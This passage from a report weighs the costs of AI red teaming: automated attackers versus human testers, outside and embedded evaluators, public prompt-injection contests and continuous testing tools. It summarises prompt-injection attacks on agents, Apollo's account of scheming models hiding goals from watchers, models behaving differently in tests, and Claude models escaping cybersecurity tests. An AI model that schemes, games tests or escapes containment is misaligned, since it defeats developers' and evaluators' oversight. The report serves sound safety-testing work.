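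| Script used on six challenges | $109 | 69.5% | $157 |
| Script used on all 30 | $29 | 69.5% | $42 |

The script becomes cheaper at the sixth challenge. If it took 40 hours to write, it would take 55 challenges to become cheaper, more than Crucible offered. These figures use medians in place of averages, which probably understates the human cost because a few users spent far longer. They also hold only if the gap in success rates comes from automation rather than from the people who chose to automate.

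The comparison also depends on the assumed wage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared people with language models on a different task, turning records of security exercises into diagrams of possible attacks. At $45 an hour, a person cost $22.50 to $67.50 per exercise and a model cost $0.05 to $0.64, so the person cost 62 to 450 times as much. At $150 an hour, the person would cost more than 200 to 1,500 times as much for the same work. In the Crucible example, a lower wage makes both the person and the script cheaper. At $45 an hour, the script would have to cover seven challenges instead of six.

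When the target is an agent, each attempt can cost so much that a person who needs fewer attempts is cheaper than software, even after wages. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the best participant needed as few as 50 queries to the target, while the automated search could use up to 800. Suppose a person spends three minutes on each of 50 queries, at a total wage cost of $375, and the software uses all 800. At two cents a query, the software costs $16 and the person $376. At $1.84, the average cost of an agent rollout in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the software costs $1,472 and the person $467. Under these assumptions, the software is cheaper only when a query costs less than 50 cents.

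The software would cost less to run if it were stopped earlier. Most searches gained little after 100 to 200 queries, and successful ones took a median of 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. With a limit of 200 queries, the break-even price rises to $2.50.

Automated attackers have a clearer advantage when a test must be repeated many times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) examined 400 automated break-in attempts on a conventional computer system and recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. At the $0.30 to $0.60 per run it cites for an earlier tool, 30 runs cost $9 to $18. Even 30 runs can reliably detect only a large difference, such as success rates of 50% and 86%. A human tester can't easily provide the same evidence at any price, because someone who has broken into a system once will remember how.

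Building a specialized attacker can also be expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, the later stages of training that shape a model's behavior, but it hasn't published a price. If the training had cost $5 million, an invented figure, the same money would have paid for about 33,000 hours of human testing at $150 an hour, nearly four times the human red teaming reported in GPT-5's system card. A company that releases new models every few months could recover such a cost, especially if it also uses the attacks to train its models to resist them, as OpenAI does. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outside testers can't benefit from it.

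Successful attacks also become more expensive after the developer has trained the target on them. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of the direct prompt injections that GPT-Red writes now succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol. At two cents an attempt, each success would cost about $40, not counting the cost of checking it. This is much weaker evidence of how well the model resists attackers who use other methods.

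### What people still do better

People still have to decide what counts as harm. The judges in AutoRISE applied their first set of rules consistently, and only a comparison with human labels showed that the rules were poor. Dheekonda and colleagues also leave the operator to choose what to test and how much risk is acceptable.

Software is getting better at the work that follows that decision. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) asked a large language model to turn descriptions of unwanted behavior into examples and grading rules. They used these to train a small attacker model, which also improved at attacks on goals it hadn't seen in training. For those new goals, they measured success with separate detection software instead of the model-written rules. A person therefore no longer has to write every test case, but someone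 must still describe the unwanted behavior. Padmakumar and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, still call human red teaming "highly desirable".

Humans' advantage in finding new kinds of attack is shrinking. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found no completely new strategies among the attacks their automated search produced. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says the automated attacker it uses to help secure its Atlas browser can find novel, realistic prompt injections without human help. Prompt injection suits automation because software can often check whether an attack worked, such as whether an agent sent a forbidden email or changed a price. Finding a new way to cause a known bad outcome is also easier to automate than recognizing a bad outcome that nobody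 had listed.

According to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a news summary, OpenAI concedes that people are still needed for multi-turn and image-based attacks. Other automated tools already run multi-turn attacks, so the multi-turn gap may be a limit of GPT-Red's training rather than of automation. In its own account, OpenAI says that human and outside testing will continue alongside GPT-Red.

Checking results may remain human work for longer. Even in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, where software tested whether an agent had carried out the attacker's task, the check sometimes failed and human judges had to settle appeals. Better judge models will reduce mistakes, but a tester needs human labels to know that a judge has improved. At five minutes each, labeling 1,100 replies would cost $13,750. Gautam and colleagues avoided that expense by using labels other researchers had published, but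 a company testing for an unusual harm probably couldn't do that.

### When to switch from software to people

One way to frame the choice is METR's (2026) "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve equal improvement on a task. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR measured it on attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, not on red teaming. Interviews with two experienced contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000.

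The agents in that test had diminishing returns. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running it again adds little once it has found most of them. An automated attacker could run out of failures to find in the same way. An agent's work also needs to be checked, since the apparent gains from two older models disappeared when METR tested them again.

Suppose a human tester finds one new failure for every $1,000 spent, while software with a budget of B dollars finds 12 × (1 − e^(−B/2000)) different failures, and so never more than 12. Both budgets include the cost of checking. In this hypothetical example, the software finds more failures than the tester until the budget reaches about $12,000, which is called the expenditure horizon.

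The tester should stop the software well before that. After about $3,600 it has found ten failures, and finding the next one will cost more than the $1,000 it would cost with a human tester. Finding those ten by hand would have cost $10,000, so the software has saved about $6,400. Spending the remaining $8,400 of a $12,000 budget on human testers would bring the total to about 18 failures, compared with 12 from either method alone.

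The $1,000 estimate assumes that people can still find new failures at the old price. If the software has already found the easy failures that people would have found first, the next one people find will cost more than $1,000, and the tester should run the software for longer. If people and software find different kinds of failure, the estimate is more reliable and the case for paying for both is stronger.

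## Should the testers be employees, outside specialists or the public?

A developer that wants people to attack its model can use its own employees, hire outside specialists or offer prizes to the public. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, did all three with its first model, Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 hours of red teaming with Handshake and 500 with Mercor, two companies that recruit experts to work on AI. In its own testing, Reflection made more than 2,000 attack attempts over 96 hours, and it also co-sponsored a public bounty.

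The outside testers spent 1,500 hours on 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, an average of about 115 hours per kind. At $150 an hour, their work would cost $225,000. The 96 internal hours would cost $14,400 at the same rate if one person worked them.

| | Employees | Outside specialists | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A salary, however much testing there is | A day rate or fixed fee, plus contracting | Prizes, plus a platform and judging |
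| Access | Code, training records and colleagues | Whatever the contract allows | Usually a website or a released product |
| Knowledge of the system | Deep | Shallow at first | Little |
| Independence | Low | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | High for testers, less so for an organizer with developers as sponsors |

### When is an employee cheaper?

An employee's loaded cost is everything the employer spends on that person in a year, including pay, taxes, benefits, equipment and management. Dividing it by an outside tester's day rate gives the number of days at which the two cost the same:

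Break-even days = yearly loaded cost ÷ outside day rate

Suppose an experienced tester earns $280,000 in salary and shares, taxes and benefits add 30%, and equipment and management add $36,000. The loaded cost is then $400,000. These figures are invented, but several of the outside rates in the next table come from the price lists discussed earlier, converted at eight hours a day and $1.30 to the pound.

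| Outside day rate | Break-even |
|---|---|
| $1,235 (Razorthorn's lowest rate, £950) | 324 days |
| $1,440 (Gallagher's maximum in North Carolina) | 278 days |
| $2,080 (AI penetration testing on G-Cloud, £1,600) | 192 days |
| $2,500 (invented) | 160 days |
| $3,520 (Accenture's maximum for a small public body) | 114 days |

A full-time employee works about 230 days a year after weekends, holidays and leave, which is too few to become cheaper than an outside tester at the two lowest rates. Meetings and training might take another 50 days and leave 180. At $2,080 a day, the employee breaks even only after replacing 192 days of outside work, so the outside tester would then be cheaper at that rate too, unless the employee works faster. An employee who already knows the system might need only 20 days for a job that takes an outsider 25, and could then do the 192 days of work in 154.

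The £40,000 chatbot test took 25 tester-days, so a company paying $2,080 a day would need almost eight such tests a year to justify hiring the $400,000 employee. If the employee's loaded cost were $200,000, it would need about four. A company with one chatbot and two major updates a year might need 50 tester-days, which would cost $104,000 from outside specialists. It has little reason to hire a full-time tester unless that person can do other useful work.

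Large developers have enough testing to keep a team busy all year, and their employees have advantages that the formula leaves out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concedes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. Employees can also ask the person who wrote the code and test a fix the same afternoon.

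However, Apollo Research thinks developers have too little incentive to look for some failures. Its impression is that developers' alignment teams are rushed and short of resources, and mainly investigate problems that make the product worse. A model that hides its goals could still be an excellent product. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to test for such failures itself, but developers' employees do face pressure to finish before the release date.

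An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

### What outsiders cost beyond their day rate

Before outside testers start, lawyers have to agree on a contract, security staff have to set up accounts, and someone has to explain the system. If this takes 60 hours at $150 an hour, it adds $9,000, or $360 a day on a 25-day job. An outsider charging $2,500 a day then costs $2,860, and the break-even point with a $400,000 employee falls from 160 days to 140. If the same firm works for 160 days, the $9,000 adds only about $56 a day. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison to reduce this setup work.

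Access to unreleased models costs more because testers may learn things that competitors would like to know. Charnock and colleagues discuss protections such as vetting, supervision, limits on what testers can take off-site, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period, which restricts the work a tester may do after leaving, could be the most expensive. If a specialist earning $2,500 a day had to give up 40 days of work for competitors, compensation would be $100,000, more than the $62,500 fee for a 25-day job.

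Testers have secrets to protect as well. A developer that sees an evaluator's private tasks could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the evaluator would then have to write new ones. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that secure access has to protect both sides. Fifty new tasks cost $600,000 in the full evaluation described earlier, so a leak could cost the evaluator more than the contract was worth.

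The evaluator's own computers are another risk. Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*, a post on the software company Waxell's blog, reports that three of the incidents in which Claude models escaped from cybersecurity tests began in a third party's test environment. Anthropic then wrote security rules for everyone who tests its models. A small firm that has to meet such rules will presumably pass on the cost.

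Outside specialists are often the only practical choice for rare subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, considers third-party assessment particularly helpful in highly specialized or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Even at $5,000 a day, a weapons specialist costs $25,000 for five days. Hiring an employee with the same knowledge for $400,000 a year would be cheaper only if the company had more than 80 days of relevant work each year. Few companies have that much, and testing for a different danger would require a different specialist.

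Paying outside testers more doesn't always get them enough access to the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo and the US government's testing center, lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. If the developer provides the final model a week before release, a larger fee can pay for more testers, but each will still have only a week to test it.

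Delaying the release can cost much more than the testing. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day. Six outside testers working for ten days at $2,500 a day each cost $150,000, but a ten-day delay postpones $50 million in revenue. Most of that money may still arrive later, though some customers could choose a competitor in the meantime. The developer therefore has a strong reason to keep outside testing short, unless the testers can start earlier.

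### Why put evaluators inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access inside a developer as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model is too late, partly because a developer's employees may use a model internally long before its release, when it could already do serious damage. Another reason is that the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them. Apollo points to the Hugging Face break-in, which arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place.

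Apollo Research's July essay on training-run assessments also discusses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The essay argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids obviously bad actions while people are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for them to interpret. An earlier version of the model might not meet both conditions. For example, it might write openly about how to get through training with its goals intact. Further training could then remove this evidence without removing the goals.

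Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and it accepts that nobody yet knows how to test for it correctly, even with perfect access. This weakens the case for paying for large assessments now. It is a weaker objection to the small trials on old training runs that Apollo proposes for developing the methods without exposing current secrets.

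The proposed assessments have three levels:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, assessors test saved versions of the model from different stages of training.
- In a data inspection, they also examine the training examples, the practice tasks and the model's attempts at them.
- In a process review, they study the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

The cost of protecting secrets differs between training data and training methods. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves them. But an assessor can remember a training method that takes two sentences to describe, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Assessors can work while training continues, so Apollo Research doesn't expect them to delay releases. If that is right, the developer avoids the $50 million delay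 in the earlier example, and even a team that costs several times as much could be cheaper overall.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The second was METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI, and it shows that working in a company's offices doesn't guarantee good access. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

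In September, the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October, will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers one large training run, and METR can set its own priorities only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to ordinary contract work.

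According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years, about 35 times as much labor as METR's three-week test. At the invented loaded cost of $400,000 per person-year, it would cost $800,000, excluding computing and the time of OpenAI's employees. A team of six that stayed all year would cost $2.4 million. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of this kind, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

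According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, the firm that worked for the British government and is now Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming. Each company's share averages at least $200 million a year, enough to employ 500 people at $400,000 each. The $1 billion is an expected investment in capacity, not a price for evaluating Anthropic's models.

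### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admits pooled or government funding would be better. A firm with a large contract has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, even if nobody asks it to change a finding. Financial auditors face the same problem, but they have to meet legal standards. Anthropic says embedded evaluation has no standards yet for access or reporting.

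METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small to check the company, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building with people from some of those companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

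Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which address part of the criticism. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access still stands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. If METR lost access, it could protest publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't restore the access.

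It is hard to find an evaluator that is both large and independent of developers' money. Accenture may be able to supply hundreds of people because a developer is paying, while METR is limited in how many it can send because it takes no money from companies. Until pooled or government funding exists, having two differently funded evaluators test the same system is probably better than relying on either alone, since a critical report from one would cast doubt on a friendly report from the other.

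Control over publication can matter as much as payment, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment show. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to limit this control. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

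A more restrictive clause covers conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could seriously limit a process review, because the reason for a decision during training may exist only in someone's memory. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers wouldn't know whether the missing information was alarming.

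Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact, editorial control for the evaluator, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An $800,000 assessment that arrives after the developer has made its decisions could still inform the public, but it wouldn't make that model any safer.

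### What do public competitions cost?

Public competitions appear to be by far the cheapest way to find failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules. Gray Swan ran it, with sponsorship from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform. The attempts and successes in the column for that competition exclude a small trial wave.

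| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | March 8 to April 6, 2025 | Three weeks |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per attempt | 9.5 cents | 14.7 cents |
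| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The higher price per success in the second competition doesn't show that the models had become safer, because that competition counted successes more strictly. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks before counting.

The cost per success also varies widely between models. In the second competition, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 14.7 cents an attempt, each success cost about $29 in prize money on Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.73 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer with a model that resists attacks well should therefore expect to pay far more per success than the average.

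Many successful attacks repeat the same failure. The first competition had 44 scenarios, and participants broke all 22 models in every one, which makes 968 combinations of model and scenario. If each combination counts as one failure, the prizes cost $177 per failure instead of $2.77. That is still cheap compared with a specialist's time, but the figure excludes most of the cost of the competition.

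The organizers had to build the scenarios, which included simulated tools and, for coding agents, copies of real software projects. They also ran a website that gave participants immediate feedback. Running the models cost money too, whether or not the developers donated access. At ten cents an attempt, 1.8 million attempts would cost $180,000, slightly more than the prizes.

Judging can be expensive as well. In the first competition, software made the initial decisions, and experts from the British and US government institutes handled appeals that needed detailed review. CSET saw judges working through the DEF CON weekend. If there were ten of them, each working 30 hours at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $45,000, more than the prize fund of the prompt-injection competition.

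The next table estimates the full cost of that competition. Only the prizes and the numbers of scenarios, attempts and successes come from the paper.

| Item | Working | Cost | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | | $40,000 | $4.63 |
| Building scenarios | 41 × 20 hours × $150 | $123,000 | $14.22 |
| Model use | 271,588 attempts × $0.10 | $27,000 | $3.14 |
| Checking successes | 8,648 × 5 minutes × $150 an hour | $108,000 | $12.50 |
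| Participants' time, less prizes | 271,588 × 1 minute × $150 an hour − $40,000 | $639,000 | $73.89 |
| Total | | $937,000 | $108.38 |

On these assumptions, the organizers and sponsors spend about $34 per success, seven times the prize money, and the participants contribute another $74 in unpaid work. The participants' time is the least certain part of the estimate, because some may have pasted the same attack into many scenarios in seconds, while others may have spent an evening on one idea. If each attempt took a minute, the prizes would pay less than $9 an hour.

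Repeating a competition spreads some of the cost. Abdulhamid and colleagues list six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and the later ones could reuse the website and judging software. The attacks collected may also be worth more to a sponsor than the ranking. The organizers of the first competition selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark, and the organizers of the second gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models.

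The public can't replace testers who know a particular product. Participants in these competitions attacked simulated situations, so a bank that sponsored one would learn about the model it rents but little about its own permissions and data. In the second competition, they also saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers often wouldn't. But participants had only one turn to trick the agent, whereas a patient attacker could try to build on its replies.

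Hundreds of people also leave such a contest knowing attacks that work. The first contest's organizers kept the full benchmark private to prevent misuse, but participants still knew the attacks they had found. This is a small problem if the developers repair the failures quickly. A company whose product contains the only copy of a valuable secret would do better with a few testers under contract.

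### Who takes the risk when only success pays?

A bug bounty pays people who find and report a failure. The two competitions worked similarly, rewarding participants for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. Gray Swan's contest, relaunched in October 2026, has $300,000 in prizes. Abdulhamid and colleagues' list of outside tests has a separate entry for Reflection's bounty for Beam, a three-week Gray Swan challenge on indirect prompt injection co-sponsored by other frontier developers. The challenge tests models inside the software that runs real agents, so it is closer to the products people use.

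At the two earlier competitions' prices per success, $300,000 would buy between 65,000 and 108,000 successful attacks. It will buy far fewer if the models have improved. OpenAI reported that one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. At that rate, with prizes of 14.7 cents an attempt, each success would cost about $295, and $300,000 would buy roughly 1,000.

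Paying only for results protects the sponsor from spending money on a search that finds nothing. The tester takes that risk instead. For someone whose time is worth w dollars an hour, who expects to work for h hours and has a probability p of winning, the smallest prize that covers the time is:

B = w·h ÷ p

At $150 an hour, 100 hours of work cost $15,000. A tester with a 60% chance of winning needs a prize of $25,000 to break even on average. The break-even prize rises to $150,000 at a 10% chance and $1.5 million at a 1% chance. The chance falls as the model improves and as more people compete for a prize that only the first finder receives.

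Suppose 20 people each spend 100 hours trying to win a $25,000 prize. At $150 an hour, their 2,000 hours of work would cost the sponsor $300,000. If one person wins, the sponsor pays the equivalent of $12.50 an hour and the other 19 earn nothing. If nobody wins, the sponsor gets the work free. Individual testers can lose a lot even when the prize is generous on average, and someone who needs a regular income may be unable to take part.

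People still enter because they enjoy the challenge, want to build a reputation or overestimate their chances. In the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Most of the others probably earned much less than the $86 average.

A bounty still leaves the sponsor with some risk, because testers can stop whenever the work looks unprofitable. If nobody claims the bounty, the model may be very secure, or the best testers may have decided after an hour that the prize was too small. A contract can require 100 hours of work and a record of every failed attempt. A bounty sponsor could get similar evidence by paying a modest fee for logged attempts and a bonus for each success, but it would then bear some of the cost it had moved to the testers.

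## What does continuous automated testing cost over a year?

Products keep changing after the outside contracts and public contests that tested them have ended. Continuous automated testing is meant to keep up with those changes, so buyers need to add up its cost over a year.

### One cycle

Each round of testing starts after a change to the application or on a scheduled date. Microsoft recommends running its AI Red Teaming Agent, a hosted testing service, when a team upgrades an application's model, before release, and on a schedule after release. The software replays stored attacks, usually generates some new ones, and sends the replies to a judge model. People check the replies the judge flags, developers fix the real failures, and the software repeats the same attacks. After the retest, HiltLock, which sells automated runs on Amazon's cloud marketplace, marks each earlier finding as fixed,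 still failing or regressed.

HiltLock's full run usually takes 12 to 24 hours, which is too long to repeat after every change if a team releases several a day. A run with a single family of attacks takes one or two hours, so the team could do one after each change and the full run at the weekend.

A company pays for most of the set-up once, but it pays for model calls, triage, fixes and retests in every cycle. A guide in Promptfoo's project files advises users to avoid paying for new attacks each time by re-running stored tests and generating new ones only when the configuration has to change.

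Maintenance costs arise less regularly. According to Synack's *What Does It Really Cost to Build AI Pentesting?*, a team may have to recheck its prompts, tools, token use and results when a provider retires a model or changes its interface. Synack sells an alternative to home-built systems, so it has a reason to make this list long, but a company that plans to test for several years will face most of these costs.

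### What the tools cost

Three well-known tools are free to download. One of them, Promptfoo, limits free users to 10,000 probes a month, and every request to the target counts towards that limit, according to its *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. Continuous monitoring comes with the paid plans, which are priced by quote. By default, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the company's own service writes the attacks and grades the replies, so a free user pays only for the target. Probes count towards the limit even if users supply their own models to write attacks and grade replies.

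NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has no such limit. It comes with more than 190 probes, each a kind of attack that can include many prompts. By default it requests five replies to each prompt, and the user pays the model's provider for all of them. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, a toolkit with a scanner for repeatable tests, also connects to paid models from outside providers.

Microsoft's hosted service is built on PyRIT, but Microsoft charges for the evaluations that determine whether an attack worked (Thigpen, 2025, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*). A customer on a Microsoft support forum calculated that safety evaluations cost €20 per million tokens, about six times the price of the model under test (Microsoft, 2025). According to another answer on Microsoft's forum, scheduled evaluations and automated red teaming can easily use more tokens than a product's real customers do.

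Of the commercial platforms on Agent Security Index's list, only Enkrypt AI has public prices. The next table shows what Enkrypt AI and HiltLock charge for a year.

| Product | Price | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's free version, garak, PyRIT | No license fee | Model use and staff time |
| Enkrypt AI, Launch plan | $149 a month | $1,788 |
| Enkrypt AI, Scale plan | $1,499 a month | $17,988 |
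| Enkrypt AI, enterprise contract | $25,000 for 12 months | $25,000, plus $0.01 per extra unit of use |
| HiltLock | $500 a run | $26,000 for weekly runs |

The monthly fee is a poor guide to how much testing a subscription includes. Enkrypt AI's *Secure your Agents in Production* lists a full assessment at 5,000 credits. The Scale plan starts with 10,000 credits, enough for two assessments, and adds 1,000 a month. Unused credits roll over only up to twice the monthly amount, so a customer who has spent the first 10,000 can't get a third assessment without buying more. The price list gives the cost of extra credits only as "your tier rate". The $25,000 contract comes from Enkrypt AI's listing on Amazon's marketplace.

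Smaller tests use fewer credits. Enkrypt AI's *Credits and Usage*, with rates from August 2026, gives this formula:

Credits = sum over categories (base rate × sum of attack multipliers) × target multiplier

The base rate is 6 to 12 credits, depending on the category of harm. The attack multiplier, normally 1 to 15, roughly matches the number of model calls an attack makes per prompt. Agents have a target multiplier of 1.5 because they take several steps per attack. Fraud has a base rate of 10, so testing an agent for it with two attacks, one with a multiplier of 1 and the other 12, uses 10 × (1 + 12) × 1.5 = 195 credits. A customer with 1,000 credits a month could run that test every week. Running the same two attacks in all eight categories would use 1,326 credits, which is more than the monthly allowance.

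HiltLock's $500 price covers an automated run on one production system. Human verification and scheduled retesting cost extra. Complex systems can also cost more, so the seller confirms the scope before a run. At the list price, a company with ten systems would pay $260,000 a year for weekly runs, excluding human verification.

Other sellers charge in different units. DeepKeep sells packages with a fixed number of runs. Protectt.ai's *AIProtectt* includes two agent scans a month and then charges for each type of attack. Gray Swan's *Free to Start, Built to Scale* lists pricing per assessment or per model, as well as packages with unlimited testing. Protect AI lists a year of its red-teaming product at $1.00 on Amazon's marketplace, evidently a placeholder for a negotiated price.

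Even prices quoted per run may not be comparable. A default scan with Microsoft's tool sends 40 attack prompts, while a run with Promptfoo can send more than 20,000. To compare prices, a buyer needs to know how many attacks a run includes and how many times the tool tries each one.

### Netguru's runs on a sales agent

Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* gives figures for tests of a product in use. The software company used Promptfoo to attack Omega, its AI sales agent, which handles multi-step tasks and connects to outside services. Each set of tests follows a security standard or a law. The table mentions OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses.

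| Set of tests | Full run | Reduced run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 6,300 probes, 79 minutes, $315 | 1,227 probes, 17 minutes, $61 |
| NIST | 7,980 probes, 100 minutes, $400 | 1,615 probes, 21 minutes, $80 |
| GDPR | 9,660 probes, 121 minutes, $483 | 1,995 probes, 25 minutes, $100 |
| OWASP top ten for language models | 12,600 probes, 158 minutes, $630 | 2,550 probes, 33 minutes, $127 |
| OWASP generative AI red teaming | 24,780 probes, 310 minutes, $1,239 | |

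The full runs used Promptfoo's recommended settings. Netguru limited the reduced runs to five test cases per plugin (a module that tests for one kind of failure) and three attack strategies. This cut the cost by about 80%.

Netguru estimated the dollar amounts by assuming 5,000 tokens per probe at $10 per million tokens, or five cents a probe. The probe counts and run times also look calculated rather than measured, because every full run has exactly 420 probes per plugin and a speed of about 80 probes a minute. An agent that opens several documents to answer one question could use far more than 5,000 tokens. The average rollout in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84, and at that price per probe the 12,600-probe run would cost about $23,000 instead of $630. Most attacks on a sales agent are probably much shorter than the leaderboard's tasks, but a company should send a hundred probes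 and check the cost before it schedules a weekly run.

By Netguru's estimate, running the full OWASP top-ten test every week would cost $32,760 a year, and running the reduced version would cost $6,604. A single full run would exceed Promptfoo's free monthly limit, and four weekly runs of the reduced version would exceed it by 200 probes.

Reduced runs are also less likely to detect that a system has become weaker. Suppose 1% of attacks normally succeed and the attempts are independent. Comparing two full runs of 12,600 probes each can reliably show a difference of about 0.25 percentage points, while with two reduced runs the difference has to be about 0.55 points. A rise from 1% to 1.4% would therefore be clear in full runs but could be mistaken for chance in reduced ones. As a compromise, Netguru suggests starting with a small run and then testing only the weakest categories more heavily.

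### An invented yearly comparison

Suppose a company can buy four one-off engagements a year at $40,000 each or set up weekly automated runs. Set-up costs $50,000, or about eight weeks of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, and each run costs $500. These figures are invented except the $500, which matches HiltLock's list price.

| | Four engagements | 52 runs, 8 hours of triage each | 52 runs, 16 hours of triage each |
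|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Testing | $160,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Triage | Included | $62,400 | $124,800 |
| Total | $160,000 | $138,400 | $200,800 |

The number of triage hours at which the two options cost the same is:

h = ((E − S) ÷ n − r) ÷ w

E is the yearly cost of the engagements, S the cost of set-up, n the number of runs, r the charge for a run and w the hourly wage. Here h is about 10.8 hours a run, enough to check 43 flags at fifteen minutes each. In a run with 12,600 probes, the automated option would cost more than the engagements if the judge flagged more than about one probe in 300. A judge that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless replies, the rate implied by AutoRISE's published scores, would raise about 450 false alarms in such a run, which would take more than 110 hours to check. The real rate is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower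 for the automated option to cost less.

The wage of $150 an hour is, if anything, slightly low for outside testers. A British supplier's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists AI red teaming at £1,000 to £1,350. If those are day rates, they come to about $160 to $220 an hour.

The more often the company runs tests, the less time it can spend on triage after each run before automation costs more than the engagements. The limit is almost 58 hours per run with monthly runs, but only 20 minutes with 200 runs a year, perhaps one after every significant change. Above 220 runs a year, the charges and set-up alone would cost more than the engagements.

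Automation looks better in the second year. If maintenance takes 100 hours ($15,000) and replaces the $50,000 set-up cost, the break-even point rises from 10.8 to 15.3 hours. A company that expects to replace the whole application within a year shouldn't count on this saving.

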